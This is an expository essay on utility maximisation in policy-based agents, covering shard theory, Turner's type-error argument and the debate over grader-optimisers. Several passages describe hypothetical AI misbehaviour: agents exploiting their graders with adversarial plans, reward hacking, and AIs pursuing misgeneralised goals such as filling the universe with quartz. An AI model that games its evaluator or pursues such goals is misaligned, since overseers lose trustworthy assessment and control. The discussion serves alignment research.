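# Utility maximisation in agents whose values are encoded in a policy

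## Policies, utility functions and orderings over outcomes

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers the outcome with the higher number or, where chance is involved, the option with the higher expected number. Economists and philosophers commonly describe rational choice as maximising such a function, but many agents contain no obvious utility function. A trained neural network takes in a situation and puts out an action, and its values, if it has any, lie somewhere in the learned connections between the two. Human brains may work in much the same way. It is unclear whether such an agent's values rank outcomes at all, and what it would mean to maximise them. In *Alignment allows nonrobust decision influences* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner called "literal value maximization" a type error for these agents, meaning that their values are not the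 kind of thing that can be maximised.

### Policies and contexts

A policy maps an agent's situation to its actions, or to probabilities of actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for training agents by trial and error, writes it as *a* = π(*z*), where *z* is the agent's internal state and *a* is the action that the policy π yields. After each action, the environment returns an observation, which the agent uses to update *z* before it acts again. The agent needs an internal state because it rarely sees everything relevant. A robot in a maze may face a door that looks just like several others, each of which calls for a different move, so a policy that reacted only to the camera image would do badly. One common remedy is a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries a summary of the past from one step to the next.

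A context is everything the policy takes as input, including the agent's internal state and bodily conditions such as hunger. Turner writes the policy as π: *C* → *A*, a function from mental contexts to actions. In his example of an imagined candy-lover, one fragment of the agent sets the subgoal of getting candy only if hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6 and the current plan makes candy look obtainable.

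A much simpler example is an agent that chooses among candy, an apple and a book, and whose whole policy fits in a small table. When hungry, it ranks candy over the apple and the apple over the book. When sated, it ranks the book over candy and candy over the apple.

| Options on offer | Choice when hungry | Choice when sated |
|---|---|---|
| candy, apple | candy | candy |
| candy, book | candy | book |
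| apple, book | apple | book |
| candy, apple, book | candy | book |

The policy fully describes what the agent does. But none of its entries is a ranked list such as "candy, apple, book", and the mechanism that produces the choices need not contain one either.

### Orderings and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from weak preference. An agent weakly prefers one option to another when it considers the first at least as preferable as the second. Weak preference is transitive if, whenever the agent weakly prefers C to B and B to A, it also weakly prefers C to A. An ordering is a transitive ranking of options. It is complete if the agent ranks or ties every pair, and partial if the agent neither ranks nor ties some pairs.

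How strong a requirement completeness is depends on what one means by preference. Someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. But if preference is just choice, as in the "revealed preference" theory popular among economists, completeness holds automatically, because an agent that faces two options will do something. A policy also always outputs something, so an agent's behaviour may not reveal a gap in its values.

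Each column of the table gives a complete ordering, but the two columns combined do not, because the agent takes candy over the book in one and the book over candy in the other. The columns agree only on candy over the apple, which is a partial ordering that leaves the book unranked.

One way to remove the contradiction is to include the context in each option's description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome defends transitivity this way, arguing that if the setting of a choice changes how the agent sees an option, the option's description should reflect the change, and otherwise the setting makes no difference. In the hunger example, the agent then has six options to rank, from candy-while-hungry to book-while-sated, and can do so without contradiction. But the table fixes the order only within the hungry three and within the sated three. It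 doesn't determine how candy-while-hungry compares with book-while-sated, a choice the agent never faces unless it can control its own appetite. Even if ties are ruled out, twenty different orderings of the six options fit the table equally well.

Over a finite set of options, a utility function that gives higher numbers to preferred options exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. For the hungry agent, the function could assign 3 to candy, 2 to the apple and 1 to the book, or equally 100, 2 and −7. Such utilities are called ordinal because only their order matters. Maximising an ordinal utility just means taking the option one ranks highest.

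Ordinal utilities are not enough to choose an action when the agent does not know what the action will bring. *Values*, a reference page on agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents), gives the example of choosing between going left, which changes nothing, and going right, which may turn out well or badly. Ranking the outcomes as good, neutral and bad does not determine which way to go. Averaging ordinal utilities does not help, because the result depends on which numbers are used to represent the ranking. Suppose the hungry agent can have the apple for certain or flip a coin for candy or the book. If candy has a utility of 3, the apple 2 and the book 1, the coin flip averages 2 and ties with the apple. Changing candy's utility to 10 leaves the ranking the same but raises the flip's average to 5.5, so the flip now beats the apple.

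Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, solved this by letting the agent's attitude to lotteries set the distances. Give the book 0 and candy 1, and look for the chance of candy at which the hungry agent is indifferent between the apple and a lottery over candy and the book. If that chance is 3/4, the apple gets 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary (with the book at 1 and candy at 5, the apple lands on 4), but the apple sits three quarters of the way up on any scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works when preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

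- Completeness: the agent ranks or ties every pair of lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when one mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent ranks every lottery *L* by its expected utility, EU(*L*) = Σ *p*ₖ *u*(*o*ₖ), where *p*ₖ is the chance that *L* gives outcome *o*ₖ. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

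People violate the independence axiom in a well-known case devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people prefer the safe option. If the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is cut to zero in both options, many of the same people prefer the risky one. The first preference requires 0.34*u*($2,400) to exceed 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both. A person with both preferences can have a complete and transitive ordering of lotteries, but they don't maximise the expected value of any utility function.

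### Scoring outcomes, or mapping situations to actions

An engineer could produce the candy agent's table in at least two ways. The agent might predict each action's outcome, score the predicted outcomes and take the action with the best score. Or a network might map the situation directly to an action without comparing scored outcomes.

Reinforcement learning can yield either design. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a new observation and a numerical reward. In model-based methods, as Murphy describes them, the agent learns how the environment responds and what earns reward, and can then use this model to search ahead before acting. In value-based methods such as Q-learning, the agent scores actions without predicting their outcomes. It learns *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward it can expect after action *a* in situation *s* (usually with later rewards counting for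 less), and takes the action with the largest *Q*.

Policy-based methods adjust the policy directly. The policy acts, receives rewards, and the training algorithm shifts the network's parameters in the direction that raises expected total reward, so that actions which tended to precede high reward become more probable in similar situations. The finished network need not contain an estimate of reward. Many of these methods also train a second function, the "critic", to estimate future reward, but it serves to make the updates less noisy, while the policy, or "actor", chooses the actions. Engineers use algorithms from this family, among others, to fine-tune language models. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, states that the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". This is a fair description of the designer's aim, but the trained agent may or may not come to pursue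 reward.

Even an agent that scores its actions may not choose the one with the highest score. A Boltzmann policy, for example, turns estimated rewards into probabilities. In a comparison that Murphy gives, two actions with estimated rewards of 4.90 and 5.10 have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 at one common setting, so the agent chooses the lower-scoring action almost half the time. When the estimates are 1 and 9, it almost never chooses the lower-scoring one.

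A direct mapping also does not rule out internal scoring. Turner thinks of a value as a "shard", a learned circuit that pushes decisions in a certain direction in certain contexts, and he includes rough code for an agent with a shard for diamonds. The agent starts from an empty plan. A generative model proposes five modifications at a time, a world model predicts their consequences, and the diamond shard scores those consequences. If the score is higher than the current plan's, the agent adopts the change. This process involves both scoring and search, but it still counts as a policy. The agent takes the first local improvement it finds rather than searching every possible plan for the highest score. A network could in principle learn a loop like this during training, and a record of its inputs and outputs might not reveal it.

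### As-if utility and represented utility

Two agents could behave exactly as in the table. One stores a number for each item in each state of hunger and compares the numbers for the items on offer. The other consists of eight separate reflexes, one for each entry in the table. The same utilities fit both agents' choices, so both have an as-if utility, which is a utility function that fits an agent's choices whether or not anything inside the agent computes it. Only the first agent has a represented utility, which is a quantity that the agent computes internally and that causes its choices.

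The two agents respond differently when something they store is changed. In the agent that stores numbers, lowering the number for candy-while-hungry to just below the apple's changes two entries together. When hungry, the agent now takes the apple both from the pair of candy and apple and from the full set. In the agent that stores reflexes, rewriting the hungry reflex for candy against book changes only that entry. When hungry, this agent then takes candy over the apple, the apple over the book and the book over candy, and no ordering fits those choices.

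Philosophers of economics have long debated a similar distinction. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent the agent's preferences. Philosophers tend to hold the mentalistic reading and economists the behaviouristic one. Okasha prefers the mentalistic reading for describing how agents choose, but thinks the behaviouristic one is indispensable to a theory of how they ought to choose.

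Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism by comparing preferences to electrons. Nobody observes either directly, but the best available theories refer to them, and in science that is the normal ground for believing that something exists. In the working version of the paper, Dietrich and List (2012) grant that the dispute makes little difference in the simplest case, where there is no risk and choices are well behaved, because exactly one ordering fits the choices. Outside that case, the same choices can have more than one explanation. They take an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest picks the medium apple from a large, a medium and a small one, but picks the small apple once the large one has gone. No ordering of the apples fits both choices. The guest may have elaborate preferences over apples-in-settings,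 or may simply follow a norm against taking the biggest, and an observer cannot tell which from the choices alone. Dietrich and List also reject what they call the "maximization dogma", the assumption that a theory of behaviour must have the agent maximise some single function. Herbert Simon's satisficing, in which an agent settles for an option that is good enough, is a respectable alternative, whether or not it is ultimately accepted.

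Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, sides with the economists, for reasons that have little to do with behaviourism. People choose from habit, on impulse or after long thought, and decision theory is also useful for rats and pigeons. A theory that leaves the mechanism of choice unspecified covers all of these cases. Thoma adds that the options in decision theory are far more finely specified than ordinary desires. I may want coffee, but I am much less likely to have a separate attitude towards coffee in the morning, on a day when I am not late, with enough left for my flatmate. The same doubt applies to the candy agent's six-item ranking. Candy-while-hungry is convenient for a theorist to rank, but the agent itself may not represent it.

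Dietrich and List rely on *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between stimulus and behaviour. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues against them that functionalist hypotheses amount to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs, which blurs the line between the two camps. This objection does not apply to represented utility, as defined above, because represented utility involves a claim about an agent's inner workings. An investigator can check that claim in a neural network by altering the quantity and observing the effect on choices. Represented utility is also a stronger requirement than Dietrich and List's. They deny that preferences reduce to brain processes, so an agent could have real preferences in their sense without any single internal quantity that tracks them.

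Three questions remain about the candy agent. Do its choices across hunger and satiety amount to an ordering of outcomes, or only to one ranking per context? If there is an ordering, would maximising it require anything beyond what the policy already does? And which quantity would the agent maximise: the output of whatever circuit pulls it towards candy, a utility that an observer has fitted to the table, or the amount of candy in the world?

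## The argument that a value inside a policy cannot be maximised

Turner's doubts about maximising a value come from shard theory, an account of how values form that he and Quintin Pope published earlier in 2022. According to the theory, a person's values are influences on decisions, learned piece by piece from experience, and the brain needs no single function that scores outcomes.

### Shard theory

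Pope and Turner begin with reinforcement learning in the human brain. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The sight activates the person's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke, so that these and similar thoughts come more readily in similar situations. Over time the person acquires a shard, in this case an influence that favours the friend's company, but only in the contexts that activate it.

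David Udell, who worked in the same research programme, traces the process from birth in *Shard Theory* (2022). A baby moves more or less at random until a lollipop lands on its tongue. Hard-wired circuits beneath the cortex detect the sugar and reinforce whatever the cortex was computing in perhaps the last thirty seconds. These circuits cannot recognise a lollipop, so they strengthen useful computations and irrelevant twitches together, and only the computations that keep leading to sugar last. One such computation might make the baby reach for any bright red disc it sees. If crying brings the disc closer, crying and reaching join into a chain. A mature shard is a large collection of such chains. Adult shards can shape long-range plans. Udell describes someone who dislikes their own egotism and turns down an offer from a top law school because they expect the school to make it worse.

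Much of this is speculative, and Udell himself thought the theory would probably not work out. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* accepts that reinforcement produces shards in artificial agents, but finds the definition so broad that it yields few surprising, testable predictions. Turner later saw some support for the theory in experiments on a maze-solving network. But his argument about maximisation needs only the theory's claim that an agent's values can consist of learned influences that are active only in some contexts. The candy agent, with its two states of hunger, fits that description.

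### The type-error argument

Turner takes "I value doing well at school" to mean that in many contexts something in the speaker's decision-making favours actions that lead to learning, good grades and the respect of classmates. A value in this sense is a subcircuit of the policy π: *C* → *A*. Turner counts decisions about what to think next as actions.

The shard in Turner's candy-lover consists of small if-then rules. One sets candy as a subgoal when hunger, sugar and the current plan meet the conditions described earlier. Another makes the person grab candy that appears at the centre of their visual field. A third makes them salivate if they hear the word "candy" while their hunger is above 20. He imagines a few thousand such rules, formed by tens of thousands of reinforcement events over a lifetime.

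If the salivation rule disappeared, the person would still grab candy and make plans to get it, so by any ordinary standard they would still value candy. The same would be true if the rule responded to "sweets" instead of "candy", or if its hunger threshold dropped to 14. Some changes would matter. If the concept of a flower replaced the concept of candy throughout, the person would eat flowers when hungry. And if they never entered a situation that activated the shard, they would eat little candy however many rules it contained. But no particular rule is essential, and Turner doubts that it makes sense to call a shard perfect or imperfect.

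This tolerance has limits. One critic pointed out that strengthening the candy shard a little might suddenly make the agent favour a terrible plan, such as killing people to take their candy. Turner agreed that such abrupt shifts probably occur and called them a key source of danger. His example therefore shows that many small changes to a value are harmless, but not how to tell in advance which ones are.

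The rules output a hand movement, a subgoal and saliva, none of which is higher or lower than another. Turner concludes that a value does not necessarily have "an ordering over its outputs, let alone a numerical rating", and asks what quantity there is to maximise.

Programmers sort data into types, such as numbers, text and lists, and each operation accepts only some of them. Taking the square root of the word "candy", for example, causes a type error. The maximising operation, argmax, takes a set of options *X* and a function *f*: *X* → ℝ that gives every option a number, and it returns the option with the highest number. The candy shard supplies no such numbers, so it has no maximum, just as there is no greatest member of the list "turn left", "brake" and "sound the horn".

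The word "necessarily" matters here because some circuits inside a policy do output numbers. Turner himself describes the strength of a rule as, roughly, its control over the "logits" of the next thought, which are the scores a network gives to possible next steps before turning them into probabilities. If a circuit adds 2 to the score of one thought and 0.5 to the score of another, it has ranked the two, at least in that context. The candy example shows that an agent can value something without rating it internally, but it doesn't show how many real agents are like that.

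### Three readings of "maximise"

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what someone means by maximising the value of candy.

On the activation reading, maximising a value means driving the output of the candy circuit as high as possible. This involves no type error, because a circuit's activity can be measured, and Turner suggests using the firing rate of the shard's output neurons. He objects that a high firing rate is the wrong thing to aim for. The circuit responds to features that usually accompany candy, so a search through every possible context for the strongest response would probably end at an adversarial input, an unusual one with no candy in it. Turner makes the same point about an agent whose diamond shard fires more strongly the more diamonds it expects from a plan. If the agent simply took the plan with the strongest firing, it would favour plans for making whatever objects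 best trigger its concept of a diamond, which need not be diamonds.

Turner is most persuasive against this reading. Someone who loves candy does not particularly want their candy neurons to fire, just as someone who loves their children does not want to be deceived into thinking that the children are well.

On the choice reading, maximising means picking whatever ranks highest in a utility fitted to the agent's choices. Whether such a utility exists depends on the agent's decisions as a whole, so the candy shard's wiring does not settle the question, and Turner's remark about the outputs of a single circuit has little bearing on it. The agent built from eight reflexes, for example, had no ratings inside it, yet its choices when hungry fitted an ordering until one reflex was rewritten.

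On the outcome reading, maximising means bringing about as much candy as possible, and candy is easy to count. Turner concedes most of this in a footnote. He writes that people who talk of maximising their values often mean doing something as great as possible relative to what they care about, and that in this sense his complaint is "pedantic". For someone who cares about several things, even this meaning requires some way of trading them off against each other.

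The outcome reading has its own difficulty, because the agent must first choose which quantity to maximise. In Turner's example, a person who values candy might eat it, collect it, or let children tour their grandiose candy factory. Eating candy, unlike collecting it, reduces the amount in the world, so the person has to decide whether to maximise candy eaten, candy owned or candy in existence. A few thousand rules about grabbing, planning and salivating may not favour any of the three.

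### Values that direct a search

Turner stands by the complaint, even if it is pedantic, because he thinks it matters for agents that search among plans. In his view, an agent's values direct its search, but the agent is not trying to find plans that get a high score from those values.

He and Garrett Baker illustrate the difference with a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first the results look the same. The boy who cares about evaluations uses his mental model of his mother to score each plan for effort and behaviour, then picks the plan with the highest total.

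As he gets cleverer, he notices that plans that put him near the gym teacher get slightly better marks, because his mother has a crush on the teacher. So he works a little less and spends more time around the gym. Much later he discovers that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard while cocking his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a mark of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The boy who cares about hard work could make the same discovery but would have no use for it, because scribbling is not hard work.

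Turner calls the evaluation-minded boy a grader-optimiser. A grader is anything that scores plans, whether it is part of the agent or an outside judge, and a grader-optimiser is an agent whose main or only aim is to optimise the grader's output. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun uses a grader but is not a grader-optimiser. He would be one if his only aim in life were to find and carry out the plan that he would rate as the most fun.

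Turner describes the hard-working boy's day at school to show that the other kind of mind is possible. The boy's friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about games during maths and learn less, so he looks for a way out of the conversation. He asks a boy called Steven about problem 3 of the maths homework and starts walking away. He never looks for the plan that he would rate as involving the most work.

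The scribbles on the blackboard are an extreme case of the optimiser's curse. Anyone who picks the highest-rated of several plans tends to pick one they have overrated. Suppose that all the plans are equally good and that each rating contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-rated plan is then overrated by about 0.85 if there are three plans, 1.5 if there are ten and 3.2 if there are a thousand. Longer plans increase the number of options. With ten available actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and the top-rated one is overrated by a little over 9 on average.

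When errors are this well behaved, even an astronomically wide search does only moderate damage. Turner worries about a different kind of error, in which a few plans fool the grader completely. A brute-force search over all plans is bound to find them, but a person in a bad mood choosing among three research projects is not. Turner thinks ordinary planning is mostly like the second case, where some error in evaluation does little harm.

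The curse is related to the problem of optimising a proxy for what one cares about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses when maximising a proxy utility function does harm, and gives everyday examples such as caring about education but measuring test scores. People discussing AI usually call this problem Goodhart's law. Turner objects to using the term for shards, because Goodhart's law concerns a proxy that something is optimising, and on his view nothing inside the agent is optimising its shards.

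For an agent that can think about its own thinking, he offers an argument about diamonds:

1. The agent chooses plans by how many diamonds it expects them to produce.
2. Deciding what to think about next is itself a choice. The agent could work on better ways of synthesising diamonds, or it could examine plans that involve simulating a hostile superintelligence, which might trick it into believing that the simulation yields diamonds.
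3. It predicts that the simulation would leave it fooled and short of diamonds.
4. It therefore works on synthesis.

People sometimes do something similar. Turner mentions a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes violently angry. If the man knows this about himself, he can stay away from the house.

The protection covers only errors that the agent can foresee. Turner accepts that such an agent will sometimes overrate a plan by accident, and that an adversary who controlled what the hard-working boy saw could fool him. But the agent has no motive of its own to look for plans that fool it. That seems to be an advantage over the grader-optimiser, although it depends on how well the agent understands its own weaknesses.

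### The designer's diamonds and the agent's

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that Turner's version seems free of conflict only because it describes the AI and leaves out the engineer who builds it. Suppose an engineer wants diamonds and tries to build an AI that wants them too. The AI learns to want diamonds as it understands them, which may differ from diamonds as the engineer understands them. The AI then finds what it considers a brilliant way to make many diamonds, but the engineer thinks it is exploiting a loophole. Using a grader leads to the same result, because the grader's idea of a diamond may also differ from the engineer's.

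Byrnes also questioned what deleting the salivation rule proves. A grader could score each plan by comparing it with a billion stored patterns and averaging the results. It would still work after losing a few patterns, just as the shard still works after losing a rule, so this kind of robustness does not distinguish shards from graders.

Nate Soares (So8res) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more pessimistic about the mismatch. He expects training on diamonds to leave an AI with various desires for things that were only correlated with diamonds during training. He thinks a universe filled with something other than diamonds would probably satisfy those desires best.

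Turner answered a similar point with an example about coffee. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child wants a mocha and is not searching for cases in which their tastes diverge. Likewise, an AI that values paperclips would be dangerous to people who value love because it would compete with them for resources, not because it wanted to widen the gap between its values and theirs. Turner attributed much of his disagreement with Byrnes to his own unclear writing, and afterwards added his definition of a grader-optimiser to the essay.

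Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was not satisfied with this kind of answer. He pointed out that an engineer might accidentally reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds, or for thoughts about pretty transparent rocks, and that the AI might then fill the universe with clear quartz while faithfully pursuing its values. Shah thought the relevant comparison was between an agent that tricks its evaluator and one whose values came out wrong, and that Turner had described only the first danger.

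One of Turner's defenders replied that any design can come out wrong in training, so grader-optimisers face this risk as well as the one specific to them. Shah did not think the number of risks settled the matter, because one large mismatch could be worse than two small ones.

The coffee example is a good answer to the claim that the AI must be looking for mistakes in its own values, but it does not reduce the difference between the engineer's diamonds and the AI's. The mismatch objection also depends on the outcome reading making sense, because an AI can fill the universe with quartz only if it is producing as much as it can of something in the world.

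### Turner's planning code

Shah's other objection was to the rough code that Turner published with the essay, in which an agent improves a plan step by step according to the score from its diamond shard. Shah was surprised to find what he called a "bog-standard consequentialist". The plan generator's only apparent purpose is to propose changes that the shard scores highly. He asked why this agent is not a grader-optimiser with the diamond shard as its grader.

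Turner compared the code to gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its error locally, but it does not reliably find the lowest possible error. A small network can sometimes reach a lower error by imitating a larger network than by learning directly from the data, which could not happen if direct training had already found the minimum. Turner argued that, similarly, an agent that accepts local improvements to its plan is very different from one that finds the highest-scoring plan.

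Shah asked what change would turn the code into a grader-optimiser. Turner's answer was to make it score plans by the predicted output of a diamond grader instead of the predicted number of diamonds. Shah replied that the planner would be choosing plans by the output of a predictive model in both cases, and that whether a plan could trick the model would depend on how good each model was at detecting tricks.

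Turner countered that the two agents would also think of different plans. If training had rewarded an agent for high outputs from a grader, the agent would have learned a lot about graders and would readily think of plans such as "study how the grader works". An agent that had earned its rewards by making diamonds would rarely think of such a plan. Similarly, a vegan campaigner and a businessman differ in the plans they come up with as well as in how they judge them. Shah agreed, but said this was an argument about how training had gone, which Turner had set aside in his original case. Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about where to draw the line, and neither he nor Shah was satisfied with any of the definitions he tried.

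Turner's points about local search and the source of plans are both reasonable, but neither shows that his diamond-seeking agent doesn't rank plans by some quantity. It ranks them by diamonds, just as the agent that cares about grades ranks them by grades.

In the code, the agent adopts only changes that raise the shard's score. (The published code mistakenly passes the old plan to the predictor, which would make every comparison a tie, but Turner's comments make the intention clear.) Any real-valued function orders its inputs, so the diamond shard has a complete and transitive ordering of predicted consequences. Because the score also causes the agent's choices, it is a represented utility.

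Turner wrote the code to show how an agent could care about diamonds without being a grader-optimiser, and the code does this by giving the agent's value a numerical score. This does not contradict his claim that a value need not have an ordering. He called the code a preliminary attempt that leaves a lot out, so it is weak evidence about how brains or trained networks work, but it is better evidence that values are hard to connect to planning without some way to compare plans.

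The ordering in the code is still limited. The agent checks only which score is higher, so the scores are ordinal. It also scores predicted outcomes, so a plan that it wrongly expects to produce a thousand diamonds gets the score for a thousand diamonds.

The agent may also never reach the plan it ranks highest. Suppose that fetching one diamond from nearby scores 1, fetching two scores 2, and building a laboratory that makes diamonds scores 1,000. If the agent can reach the laboratory plan only through a plan to buy equipment, which scores 0 by itself, it will reject that step and settle for two diamonds. The plan it ends up with depends on which changes the generative model happens to propose. An observer who fitted a utility function to the agent's final choices from all possible plans might get a different ranking from the one inside the shard.

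The code also contains only one shard. A person with a job, friends and a love of candy has many shards, and when these conflict they may produce only a partial ordering. Turner does not specify how to combine the shards' scores.

Other artificial agents come closer to a full search. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* considers the claim that reinforcement learning produces actors rather than graders, and concludes that it seems about right for simple methods that adjust a policy directly. But MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play board games and Atari games, appears to search for actions that it predicts will lead to high value. "Maximise" is a fair, if approximate, description of what such a system does at each move.

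### What counts as an error

Turner's reflective agent avoids plans that would fool its own values. Vivek Hebbar, an alignment researcher, asked what the agent would be fooled about. To improve how it evaluates plans, the agent needs a standard for judging one evaluation better than another.

Hebbar suggested that the agent is loyal to an idealised utility function, *U*, which its internal evaluator, Eval, only roughly approximates. Suppose Eval assesses the plan of searching very widely and choosing whatever Eval scores highest. Eval can infer that, being imperfect, it must give some terrible plans very high scores. It therefore gives the wide search a low score, because the search would probably do badly by *U*. The same set-up explains self-improvement, since Eval would favour being replaced by a successor that it judged to be closer to *U*.

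Turner liked the idea as a description of someone who cares about their family and knows their judgement is unreliable, but he rejected it as an account of how people work. He wrote that a person is "shards all the way down, and all the way up", with no ideal utility function as a second source of caring.

This is plausible as a claim about mechanism, and Hebbar may never have meant to deny it, but it leaves his question partly unanswered. In the diamond example, the agent counts as fooled when it expects many diamonds and gets few, so the standard is the number of diamonds in the world. Turner's argument for reflective agents therefore relies on something very like the outcome reading, in which the agent compares plans by how much of the valued thing they would produce.

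Diamonds are an easy case because they can be counted. A man who thinks he judges his family unfairly when he is tired has nothing similar to count. He can compare his tired judgements with his rested ones, but if a value is just an influence that is active in certain contexts, it is not obvious why the rested judgement should be the correct one. Hebbar's *U* would determine which judgement is correct, but it is neither a represented utility nor an as-if utility, since nothing in the man's head computes it and his actual choices do not fit it.

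### Values that an agent makes explicit

A critic in the discussion headed *Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against* accepted that maximising a shard is incoherent, but argued that people convert their shards into conscious goals. The hard-working boy can notice that his shard tends to push him towards hard work, and adopt "working hard" as a goal. He can then pursue it in situations the shard has no rules for. Suppose a pandemic sends him to live on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never disciplines him, while he follows his lessons on recorded video. Most of the cues that used to set him working are gone. If he relied on them, he would get little done at first, but with an explicit goal he could look out for new distractions and plan around them.

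This is a strong reply to the type-error argument, because it explains how an agent made of shards could come to maximise in the outcome sense. The critic also predicted that a sufficiently advanced AI would make all its values explicit and "stitch up its shattered values into some unitary utility function", which might look very different from the original shards. The critic compared this to a kind person who turns ordinary scruples into a strict utilitarian creed and becomes an extremist. The prediction also requires the premise that coherent decisions need a single utility function. The island example doesn't support that premise, because the boy has made one value explicit without merging it with the rest.

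Udell, though a supporter of shard theory, had already taken a position between Turner's and the critic's. He described shards as "what utility functions look like for bounded trained agents". A ranking of all possible worlds is far too big for a brain to hold, so the brain holds a few shards, which act like separate terms of a utility function. If the shards could bargain with one another perfectly, the person would behave roughly like someone maximising a blend of them. In real people the shards bargain badly, so someone with a drinking problem may carefully avoid bars for weeks and then binge when a drink is in front of them.

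*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* is a later discussion, prompted by language models that write out their reasoning, with a similarly divided verdict. It concludes that shard theory describes current language models fairly well and that they are not maximisers, but that more intelligent and reflective systems would probably become maximisers. Both conclusions are judgements rather than experimental results.

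Even perfect bargaining might not produce a unique utility function. Udell imagines capable shards agreeing on a common rule that satisfies each shard in the contexts where that shard is active. In contexts where no shard is active, the rule could be almost anything. Two people with identical shards could therefore arrive at different utility functions, both consistent with everything the shards had ever made them do.

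## Which utility functions a policy determines

On the choice reading, an agent maximises a utility function fitted to its choices. This reading is informative only if some behaviour fits no utility function, and it identifies a value only if the functions that do fit the agent's choices agree with one another. Reinforcement learning researchers have proved results on both points.

The agent's world is modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A reward function gives each step a number, and the reward is Markov if that number depends only on the current step. The value of a policy, *V*, is the expected total of these numbers, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher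 value.

The theorems cover any assignment of numbers to steps, whether it was used in training or an observer invented it afterwards to explain the agent's behaviour. A reward function invented this way is an as-if utility for single steps.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that in any environment, any policy is optimal for some reward function. The proof uses a reward function that gives 0 to every action the policy sometimes takes in a given state, and −1 to every action it never takes there. No reward is above 0, so no policy can total more than 0. The given policy never incurs a −1, so it totals exactly 0 and is optimal. If the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, it is also the only optimal policy.

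This works even for the agent with the rewritten reflex, whose choices when hungry did not fit any ordering, because the construction assigns numbers to choices from particular sets of options instead of ranking items. Taking the book when the options are candy and the book gets one number, and taking candy when the options are candy and the apple gets a separate one, so the two cannot contradict each other.

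The resulting reward function only restates the policy. To write it down, an observer must already know what the agent does in every state, so it cannot be used to predict behaviour the observer does not know. Even a stone on a table maximises a reward for lying still, so maximising some reward function is no evidence that an agent has goals. Rohin Shah has used this point against arguments that capable agents must be utility maximisers.

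The claim becomes substantive when we restrict what the reward may depend on. Suppose it may depend only on which item the candy agent ends up with, and not on hunger or the other options. For the agent's behaviour to be optimal, candy and the book must then have equal rewards, because the agent takes candy over the book when hungry and the book over candy when sated. The apple must have the same reward too, because when hungry the agent takes candy over the apple and the apple over the book.

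The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, so this reward is always a possible answer to what an agent is maximising. The construction in the proof sometimes gives this answer too. If an agent takes candy with probability 0.7, the apple with 0.2 and the book with 0.1, it sometimes takes each action, so every action gets a reward of 0. Under that reward, always taking the book would be just as good as the agent's own policy.

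### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Even without the zero reward, this set contains very different functions.

Some of the variety comes from a kind of bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Each state *s* has a "potential" Φ(*s*), which can be any number, and the bonus adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. If γ is 0.9, and the potential is 10 when the candy agent is sated and 0 when it is hungry, the bonus adds 9 to the reward when the agent goes from hungry to sated, subtracts 10 when it goes from sated to hungry, and subtracts 1 on each step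 that it stays sated.

The bonuses in this reward function don't change which policies are optimal, although they make the agent seem to care a great deal about being sated. Going from hungry to sated and straight back brings a discounted total of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Over a whole history the bonuses cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which the agent doesn't control. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change may make the old optimal policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

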